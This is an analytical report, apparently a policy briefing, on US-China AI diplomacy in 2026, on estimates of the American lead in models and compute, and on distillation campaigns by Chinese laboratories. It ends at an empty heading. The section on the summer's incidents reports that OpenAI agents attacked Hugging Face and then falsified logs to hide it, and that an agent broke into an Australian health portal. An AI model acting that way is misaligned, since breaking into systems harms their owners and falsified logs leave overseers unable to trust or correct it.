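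### Commerce in models, an arms race in chips

Most of the two countries' conduct looks more like commercial rivalry than an arms race.

| What to watch | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Companies and their investors pay for frontier models | Companies pay for models; the state backs chips and robotics |
| Compute | Companies build their own giant data centres | Huawei coordinates a national network of chipmakers; laboratories remain short of chips |
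| Secrecy | Companies keep most of their best models closed and charge for access | Many companies publish their weights and detailed technical reports |
| Trade | The government withholds the best chips but licenses the older H200 | Companies order few H200s; the government blocked Meta's purchase of a Chinese-founded AI company |
| First users | Mostly paying customers, while the Pentagon sets up a command for autonomous warfare | Factories, shops and public services, while the armed forces pursue AI too |

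Of all this behavior, China's willingness to let companies publish their best models openly is the hardest to reconcile with an arms race. A state that regarded those models as weapons would not let foreigners download them. But companies with less money also use open publication to win users from richer competitors, and Beijing could forbid it if the models became more dangerous.

On chips, by contrast, each government reacts to what the other does. Chan traces China's current drive for self-sufficiency to American restrictions imposed under Trump's first administration and again under Biden in 2022 and 2023. He says these pushed Chinese leaders into a programme he likens to the Manhattan Project. In September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Beijing answered a month later with sweeping controls on rare earth metals, which foreign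 manufacturers need. Both sides then shelved these measures under a truce. The Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again on 16 November 2026, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen, and China threatened countermeasures.

The two countries are in a security dilemma over chip exports. Washington says it is denying chips to China's military, while Beijing sees an attempt to hold back its whole economy.

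### The first talks, 2023 and 2024

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up an emergency line for AI. The leaders approved further talks, to begin in Switzerland the next year.

Those talks, in Geneva, went badly. A large American delegation wanted to discuss AI systems that escape human control. Four people who were there told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed the risk as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls.

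Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, gives two explanations for the failure. He says that Chinese officials "naturally view any American diplomatic initiative involving limitations" on a capability as a trap, and that they thought loss of control had little to do with how China was using AI. Either would have been enough to prevent a deal. But the named witnesses to the Geneva talks are all American, and a Chinese participant might say that Washington wanted to discuss safety while refusing to discuss the restrictions it had just imposed.

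In November 2024, Biden and Xi reached an agreement in Peru. The Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, which carries a report by the news agency AFP, describes it more narrowly, as requiring humans to keep control of the decision to fire. The narrower wording would allow AI to analyse radar signals and recommend a launch, as long as a person made the decision. Either promise was easy to make, since few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine. Sullivan still valued the agreement as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but found them uninterested.

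### What changed minds in 2026

Claude Mythos revived the talks. Anthropic withheld the model from public release in the spring of 2026 because hackers might exploit it, and people in industry and government regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into banks, hospitals and government databases. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said at the time that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks on governing AI, because most believed the winner would take all.

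Mythos also showed Chinese researchers how far behind they were. Many of them, according to Remler, were "impressed by the model to the point of despair". In game theory terms, Mythos raised both governments' estimates of the chance of a disaster, which is a reason to cooperate, and of how bad it would be to lose, which is a reason to race. This may be why the alarm led to talks but not to restraint.

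This summer's incidents gave the diplomats something concrete to discuss. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to reporting relayed by the US government broadcaster VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health data. A runaway agent can reach systems in another country within seconds, and a government that finds a foreign AI system inside its networks may be unable to tell an accident from an attack. The incidents made it harder to call runaway AI theoretical, as the Chinese delegation had in Geneva. But they cannot explain Beijing's decision to talk, because Xi had already agreed to talks in May.

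### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, shortly after the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). The White House did not say in its memo that the Chinese government had approved the campaigns.

Both governments say the presidents discussed AI, but they emphasised different results. Bessent announced a "protocol" for AI, particularly to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". On 19 May, a Chinese spokesman confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. Neither account mentioned any limit on what the two countries could build. The White House presented the summit overall as a businesslike trade reset, while Beijing called it the start of several years of "strategic stability",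 according to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima (2026) republished.

The United States and China could share the aim of keeping powerful AI away from terrorists and criminals, but a serious rule against letting non-state actors have dangerous models would require more of China. Chinese companies that publish their models' weights cannot refuse a customer, so China would have to give up a successful commercial strategy. The rule would change much less for OpenAI or Anthropic, because most leading American models are closed and their owners can choose who uses them.

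Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing suggested to AFP that the governments discuss chips in separate meetings, to improve the atmosphere. That would avoid a repeat of Geneva, but the AI talks would then exclude chips, which are the subject Beijing cares about most and one of the few things Washington could offer in exchange for restraint.

### The Washington summit and the incident channel, September 2026

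Preparations for Xi's visit included AI from the start. On 20 September Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York to discuss trade, and their teams also discussed AI-related issues, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent's priority in those meetings was an emergency channel.

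Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. In his opening remarks at the White House, he described healthy competition as a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, not one with winners and losers, Financial Express' *US-China talks* reported. He also said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. His foreign minister, Wang Yi, went further after the visit, saying that a fair relationship meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Chinese state-media supplement in the Los Angeles Times. Taken literally, that would rule out trying to use superintelligence to dominate the other country. But a government that is behind would be expected to say this, and Wang offered no way to check it.

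At the summit, the two governments confirmed the dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their published lists of results agree on this but differ in the details. According to Yeni Şafak's *US and China reach $30B tariff consensus* (2026), the White House said the countries had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), does not mention this agreement and calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Washington promised the next exchange "by November", while Beijing promised it "in November". The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but it omits Trump's call for nuclear arms control talks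 with China and Russia, which is in the American account.

The channel could be the most useful of these results, but it still lacks rules. Berkowitz notes that neither side has said which incidents would qualify or what it would have to disclose. Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an agent that breaks into computers in either country should trigger a call. Chan expects a higher bar, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the victim had been Chinese, the attack on Hugging Face would probably have met Triolo's standard but probably not Chan's, because the damage was small.

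Triolo also lists what the governments would need to do before the channel could work. Each must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, so that it has the information to pass on. The two must then agree on a threshold for reporting and employ technical staff who can judge whether a case meets it. They also have to protect secrets, because a useful warning may reveal how a system works or which weakness it exploited. The country that is ahead would give away part of its lead by reporting everything, but it has to report enough for the other side to understand what happened.

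### The Shenzhen understanding, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. Bessent announced the main result for AI on CNBC the next day and gave two versions of it. One was that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". The other was that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

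If a general orders a swarm of drones to attack an airfield and the drones choose their own targets, the second version allows the attack because a person launched it, but the first may forbid it because software decides whom to kill. volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, raises the same question and notes that the American administration has not answered it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

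Beijing's account is vaguer. According to the Czech report, China's foreign ministry said the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the summit contains the understanding. The understanding covers more weapons than the 2024 nuclear agreement, but for now it rests on Bessent's description of a private conversation.

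Both armed forces also have a reason to test its limits. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. Waiting for a human takes time, and Liao warns that commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendation unless the rules set out which decisions people must make.

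Trump did not mention chips in his opening remarks in Shenzhen, and China left them out of its published account of the meeting, CNA reports. Avoiding the subject in public helped the summit go smoothly but did not settle the dispute.

### After Shenzhen

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November as promised. The presidents talked about AI, but CNA's account of the summit describes no session of the dialogue. CNA quotes Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research, who thought a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably made talks on AI safety less likely. She said Beijing sees officials in Washington fighting one another over chip policy and does not know whom to talk to.

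The G20 summit of leading economies will not take place until 14 and 15 December, near Miami, according to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026). Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States there, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the members to agree on a pact of common AI standards. But he will probably avoid any substantial move in Miami and begin with private talks, aiming for a deal at the Manchester summit in November 2027, according to a Politico article relayed by enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which describes an American administration that resists international regulation.

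American politics may also make agreements harder to reach. The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA that the window for preserving the present calm "is closing", and he expects more retaliation between the United States and China once the new members take their seats in January.

### Cooperation that leaves the race alone

The two governments compete over chips, models, military uses of AI and sales to the rest of the world. They cooperate, or say they want to, on accidents, misuse by criminals and terrorists, and keeping people in charge of the most serious military decisions. Cooperation in these areas protects both countries and appears not to weaken either relative to the other, at least until someone writes the detailed rules. Bessent explicitly separated the two when he said that the Shenzhen understanding had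 "nothing to do with competition".

None of the agreements limits how capable AI systems can become. The nuclear agreement and the Shenzhen understanding concern how armed forces use AI, and the incident channel covers what governments tell each other after something goes wrong. Both countries could keep every promise they have made and still train models of any size, automate AI research completely and build superintelligence as fast as their chips allow.

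Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on the National Security Council, suspects that September's modest results are close to the most the two governments can agree on. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to freeze the contest. Melanie Sisson of Brookings is a little more hopeful, and told VOA that even a small agreement could become a foundation for later ones. The incident channel is the best candidate because it would require each government to find out what its own AI companies' systems are doing, which it would also need to know to enforce a limit. For now, China has not promised to match an American pause.

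## What a lead is and how large the American one is

If American companies slow down alone, the time they have before China overtakes them depends on the size of their lead. Estimates from 2026 range from nothing to more than a year, partly because people use "lead" to mean different things.

### Four kinds of lead

A lead in released models is the easiest kind to observe, because anyone can give the best American and Chinese models the same tests. It matters to customers, and it shows what people outside the companies can do with AI.

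A lead in unreleased models also includes systems that companies have finished but use only internally. This lead matters most for recursive self-improvement and loss of control, since both can happen inside a company before it releases a model.

A lead in compute lets a country run more experiments and more copies of each model. It is harder to lose than a lead in models, because a thief can copy a model's weights but not a data centre.

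A country leads in use if its economy and armed forces get more done with AI, even if its models are worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* expects China to do best here, because it already outdoes the United States in most advanced manufacturing and could put older AI into robots, drones and missiles. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) judged that use would probably decide who benefits from AI, but found no clear leader. Consumer figures favour the United States. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week. These figures don't cover the armed forces, whose use of AI is largely secret.

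Suppose two countries have equally good models, but one can run nine times as many copies. Tests of the models would show no lead, but if each copy does the work of one programmer, one country could have the equivalent of 900,000 programmers and the other 100,000. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates the US advantage in compute at about nine to one and argues that the United States could have this kind of lead. It could then field several AI defenders against every AI attacker.

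The American advantage in compute can grow after subtracting what each country uses for research. If the United States had 900 units of compute and China had 100, the ratio would be 9 to 1. If China used half of its compute for research, an American laboratory could match that research with 50 units. That would leave the United States with 850 units for other work and China with 50, a ratio of 17 to 1.

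But nine times as many copies would not produce nine times the results. One attacker that gets through may be enough to shut down a hospital, and many copies of a mediocre scientist may never find what a better one would. Research also speeds up by less than the increase in compute. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root. A country with more compute could therefore remain the stronger AI power after losing its lead in models, but not if its rival's models became much better.

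### Counting the months

A lead in months is usually measured as the time since the best American model was only as good as the best Chinese model is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to reach today's American level. It is more useful for planning a pause, but it requires a forecast.

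The two measures differ when progress is uneven. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models, a category that Chinese companies lead, trailed the best closed models by eight points on an index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The backward-looking gap was only four months because closed models had recently improved very quickly. Epoch AI puts the frontier's average pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and at that pace gaining eight points would take about seven months.

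Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. It estimates test difficulty and model ability together, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. For each day since 2023, Epoch took the best Chinese model and found the last date on which the leading American model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which had been released 14 months earlier.

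This is the most thorough measurement, but its model data end in December 2025 and individual scores are imprecise. The plausible range for DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the best Chinese models at the time, spans about six points, or five months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own results, the model was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

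The choice of tests explains much of the difference. DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks and came within five percentage points on two more. It did much worse on hacking challenges (32% against 46%), rewriting software in another programming language (44% against 60%) and abstract puzzles (46% against 63%). CAISI weights five subjects equally, and hacking and abstract puzzles have one test each, so those two tests account for 40% of the total weight. Critics can fairly object to this weighting, and outsiders cannot rerun CAISI's private tests.

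Still, CAISI's figure deserves more trust than DeepSeek's. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and developers cannot easily train a model on questions they have never seen. All the models scored 90% or more on the mathematics tests, so those tests do little to distinguish between them. On CAISI's scale, if DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of completing a task, GPT-5.5, then the best American model in the comparison, has about a 93% chance.

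The UK's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap, judging DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 comparable to closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV. People who argue about a slowdown use similar numbers. 80,000 Hours reports that Amodei puts the American lead at six to twelve months and that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, has put it at six to nine. Both figures are judgements rather than measurements.

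### The model that "erased" the lead

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. scaling01 calculated a backward-looking gap of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on that index.

The same calculation on Epoch's index gave 4.4 to 5.3 months, using a preliminary score that scaling01 worked out from the first test results. Artificial Analysis gives 58% of its weight to agents and short programming tasks, which suited Kimi K3. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Even in Moonshot's own comparison, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 benchmarks. That comparison included no benchmarks in hacking, biology or chemistry.

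scaling01 also estimated the forward-looking gap. If past trends continue, Chinese models will match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, around March 2027, or 11 months later. Kimi K3 could therefore support a claim that China was under two months, about five months or almost a year behind.

By mid-September the same model had fallen to ninth place because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A measured lead shrinks when a follower releases a model and grows when the leader does, even if both laboratories make steady progress between releases.

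### What release dates hide

All these estimates date a model from its release, which probably understates the American lead. ChinaTalk observes that Anthropic and OpenAI often use their most capable models internally for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush to release theirs. Its author personally estimates that this difference adds about two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate.

Mythos shows how large the difference can be. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to a version from 24 February 2026, but the public could not use a model of similar ability until Fable 5 came out in June. For about three and a half months, a comparison of released models would have missed the best American system. The early version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic later described, so the actual gap could be shorter.

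Legal uncertainty can have the same effect. In July, scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had finished better models but were holding them back because they did not know what the government would allow. Both companies released new models within two months, but those models may not have been ready when Kimi K3 appeared.

The correction is uncertain because outsiders know even less about unreleased Chinese models. Chinese companies also delay releases. Zhipu has reportedly postponed some because it lacks chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

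### What Chinese developers think

Chinese companies publish test results that put them close to the frontier, but some of their leaders are less confident about overtaking it. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told his AI staff not to train on other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that unless China became more original, it would "forever be a follower".

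Neither man gave a number of months, and Zhang may have stressed the drawbacks because he was trying to change how his staff worked. But their remarks fit the pattern that AI Under Heaven describes, in which a Chinese equivalent follows each important American model after about four to six months.

### Why the compute ratios differ

Published estimates of the American advantage in compute range from less than 4:1 to 16:1, partly because they date from different times. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%, a ratio of 5:1. Parrack's estimate of 9:1 is from October 2026.

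National totals also include chips that never help to build a frontier model, and they don't show how many companies share the rest. Parrack puts the ratio between one leading American laboratory and its Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 to 1. This is consistent with a national ratio of 9 to 1 if, for example, the leading American laboratory has 140 of its country's 900 units of compute and the leading Chinese laboratory has 40 of 100. China has less compute, but a larger share of it is in one laboratory. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China goes much further and pools two-thirds of its compute in a single project, which leaves the largest American company with less than twice as much compute as that project.

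The figure of 16 to 1 comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk describes it as the ratio of the top American laboratories' compute to that of the Chinese laboratories, including what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. 80,000 Hours presents it as the ratio between the two countries, which would contradict Parrack's estimate.

Even if the 16 to 1 ratio compares groups of laboratories, it is hard to reconcile with 3.5 to 1. If China had three equally large laboratories, and each leading American laboratory had 3.5 times as much compute as one of them, the United States would need almost 14 leading laboratories to reach 16 to 1, and it has perhaps five. The two estimates therefore probably cover different companies or different chips, or one of them is wrong.

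### Converting compute into months

A compute advantage can be turned into time by asking how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present position. The calculation uses effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses it. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, it grows by *g* to the power *t*/12 in *t* months. Setting this equal to the compute ratio *r* gives

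months = 12 × ln(*r*) / ln(*g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. IFP estimates that 16 to 1 should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Since ln(16) is 2.77, ln(*g*) must be 12 × 2.77 / 13, or 2.56, which means that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year.

That rate is plausible while investment is booming. Amodei estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls fourfold each year, so spending would have to grow a little more than threefold a year to supply the rest. If spending stopped growing, only the fourfold fall in cost would remain, and the same ratios would correspond to much more time.

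| Compute ratio | Months if effective compute grows 13-fold a year | Months if it grows fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 (top laboratories, IFP) | 13 | 24 |
| 9 to 1 (countries, Parrack) | 10 | 19 |
| 5 to 1 (countries in 2024, AI Futures Project) | 8 | 14 |
| 3.5 to 1 (leading laboratories, Parrack) | 6 | 11 |

Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. The formula gives 11 months at the faster rate and 20 months at the slower one.

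Faster progress, by contrast, shortens the lead in time. If AI systems doubled the growth rate to 26-fold a year, a 16-to-1 advantage would amount to a lead of only 10 months. The leader's advantage in ability would be just as large, but the follower would reach the leader's current level sooner.

The formula works only if both sides turn compute into ability equally well and devote the same share of their compute to frontier models, and if the ratio between their compute has been steady for some time. It also leaves out anything the follower learns from the leader, so it gives the unassisted lag, which is how far behind a follower would be if it had to do everything itself. Ideas spread quickly in practice. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

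How much Chinese laboratories appear to gain from American work depends on which ratio is right. At 16 to 1, they should be 13 months behind, so the measured gap of seven months suggests that they gain about half a year. At 3.5 to 1, they should be only six months behind, so the same gap suggests that they gain little.

### Has the gap been widening?

Until the summer of 2026, most evidence pointed to a narrowing gap. The UK institute's estimate of four to seven months is down from six to ten for most of 2025, NDTV reports. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference on LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, at 3% in October, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, called a gap of about 3% the lowest on record.

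The UK institute's finding is stronger evidence than benchmark scores, because a percentage difference in scores can't be converted into a length of time. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4, but those 2.3 points might represent a few weeks' work or a year's. Later in the autumn, Tom's Hardware reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 28% below Claude Fable 5.2's 65.

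The lead in released models has therefore probably grown since the summer. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch report that put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic has since surpassed. It also suggests that the gap could grow to nine months as chips become harder to rent and American models harder to copy. However, part of the recent change comes from tests Artificial Analysis added, on which Chinese models do worse. One strong Chinese release could also reverse the trend, as Kimi K3 briefly seemed to in July.

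Better measurements may not settle how much of this lead the United States can safely give up. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that several people in Washington wanted a larger lead before they would feel comfortable slowing down, but none could say how large.

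## How followers copy the leader, and how copying is prevented

The United States could get a larger lead by advancing faster or by limiting what Chinese companies learn from American ones. How much limiting this learning would achieve depends on what Chinese companies learn now. ChinaTalk calls progress made by learning from the leader "drafting", after the cyclist who keeps up with far less effort by riding close behind another. The best-known form is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Followers also gain from published ideas, cheaper training materials and stolen secrets.

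### Why it is cheaper to follow

AI companies use most of their compute on experiments, according to Epoch AI. Experiments often fail, and the leader must run the failures as well as the successes, while a follower that hears what worked can start from that. Even knowing that something is possible helps. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers), several companies built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth as much as o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

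Ideas spread through papers, gossip and researchers who change employers, but this takes time. Even a company that understood a new method on the day it came out might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving during those months. American companies also read Chinese papers. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if they could copy the results. Epoch AI therefore doubts that borrowed ideas could make up for having a tenth of the compute.

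Training materials get cheaper with time. Frontier companies pay high prices for the newest datasets and practice environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. ChinaTalk reports that suppliers often sell the same materials more widely, and for far less, some months later. A company that waits can spend the savings on something else. Defences against distillation will not stop this, because the follower is buying the materials, not extracting them from the leader's model.

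Distillation lets a follower skip some of the most expensive work. To teach a model to repair software, a leading company has it attempt each task many times and rewards the attempts that succeed. The follower sends similar tasks to the finished model and trains its own model to imitate the answers, so it pays for one good answer rather than many failed attempts. The most valuable part to copy is the reasoning the model writes before its answer, because this shows how to solve the problem. But the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, points out that a model usually needs a lot of trial and error of its own before it can reason well in many different settings.

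### What copying is worth in months

The most explicit estimate of how much distillation helps comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), as reported by ChinaTalk. IFP expects a 16-to-1 disadvantage in compute to put Chinese laboratories 13 months behind, and it thinks distillation lets them recover about 6.5 of those months. The remaining lag of about 6.5 months is close to the average gap that Epoch AI measured.

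Saving 6.5 months is equivalent to a fourfold saving in compute. If a follower gets four times as much out of every chip, its 16-to-1 disadvantage shrinks to 4-to-1. This halves the lag, because the lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that distillation cuts the compute needed by about a factor of four.

Some of that evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used R1's outputs to train several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI gives the results.

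| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Other mathematics (MATH) | Advanced science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, the teacher | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The larger students came close to their teacher, while the smallest lost more than half its score on two of the three tests. A follower therefore needs enough chips to train a large student, which is why IFP regards chip controls as a defence against distillation too.

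Epoch AI found that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given science score several times over, and for a given score on MATH at least a hundredfold. These results support the claim that distillation helps a lot, but they differ too much to support a figure as exact as 6.5 months. On IFP's assumptions, a twofold saving across all abilities would be worth about three months and an eightfold saving about ten. The experiment also overstates the benefit of distilling American models, because DeepSeek could use all of R1's reasoning, while American companies now hide their models' reasoning. And it tested short questions with known answers, not the long tasks that agents carry out. Epoch AI also looked at broader evidence, including an open model called Olmo 3 that needed a sixth of the training text of its rivals, and concluded only "weakly" that distillation cuts the compute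 needed several times over. IFP's fourfold saving fits that range but was not measured.

IFP's own August 2026 report instead puts the American compute advantage at 10 to 1 and the lead at about eight months, and says that countering distillation could add about seven more. Without distillation, China would then lag by about 15 months. But a tenfold advantage amounts to a 15-month lead only if effective compute grows about sixfold a year, half the rate used for the 13-month figure. IFP attributes the seven months to "a US industry estimate", and the industry wants the government to protect it against distillation.

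According to ChinaTalk, drafting as a whole is probably worth more than 6.5 months, because distillation doesn't include cheaper training materials, stolen models or borrowed research ideas. This is plausible, but if drafting is worth nine months and China is seven months behind, China would be 16 months behind without it, three months more than compute explains. Chinese companies would then have to be worse than American ones at turning compute into capability, perhaps because American companies can hire more of the best researchers.

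Many people believe that Chinese companies stay close to the leader because they are unusually efficient, rather than because they copy. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) argues that open publication lets China innovate near the frontier despite its shortage of compute. Developers elsewhere use and modify Chinese models, which helps improve the models and attracts more users. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face.

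Epoch AI replies that discovering efficient methods takes compute, because researchers must test them, often at large scale. American companies can run more tests and pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google produced many of the most important advances, including reasoning models. Epoch AI accepts that scarcity may push Chinese companies to try riskier ideas, and DeepSeek has had some notable successes. But when DeepSeek publishes a method, its American competitors can use it too.

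This is a strong reply to the claim that Chinese companies out-invent American ones, though they could still be modestly more efficient. If Chinese companies used their chips twice as efficiently as American ones, that would account for about three months, or half of what IFP attributes to distillation.

### The extraction campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of extracting Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

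In June, Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The totals in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, were far larger. The daily average in the table is the total divided by the number of days in the period.

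| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

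Anthropic also named MiniMax again, and SenseTime, which it says bought recorded conversations with Claude from data sellers. Alibaba's traffic seems to have grown after the June letter. Even if all 28.8 million of the earlier exchanges took place in May and early June, more than 120 million remain for the following eight weeks, or over two million a day. But some of these may be older exchanges that Anthropic traced to Alibaba only later.

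The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company learned. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models'. They kept at least some of the exchanges for training, but others may have served only to answer the customer. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Some companies also gained in ways other than distillation. Alibaba, for example, had Claude help build its practice environments and the software it uses to develop models.

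Forwarding requests exposed Chinese secrets to an American company. Anthropic says that one person whose request Moonshot forwarded was probably affiliated with the Chinese military and had uploaded surveillance footage of a single individual. An engineer's requests revealed passwords belonging to several large Chinese companies. The Chinese government may therefore have its own reasons to stop the forwarding.

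Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's figures, which come from its private records. Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, since it competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter controls on their chips. But OpenAI made similar accusations on 12 February, and the White House did so on 23 April, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank.

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. A paper from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai complained that American laboratories were treating distillation, a widely accepted industry technique, as theft and a threat to national security. Companies do commonly distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and the Jamestown Foundation, though critical of the Chinese laboratories, calls distillation good for competition. The dispute is about permission, and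 Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the American companies' industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. Anthropic also alleges fraud, including the use of stolen payment cards, which would be illegal whatever the buyer did with the answers.

### Defences against distillation

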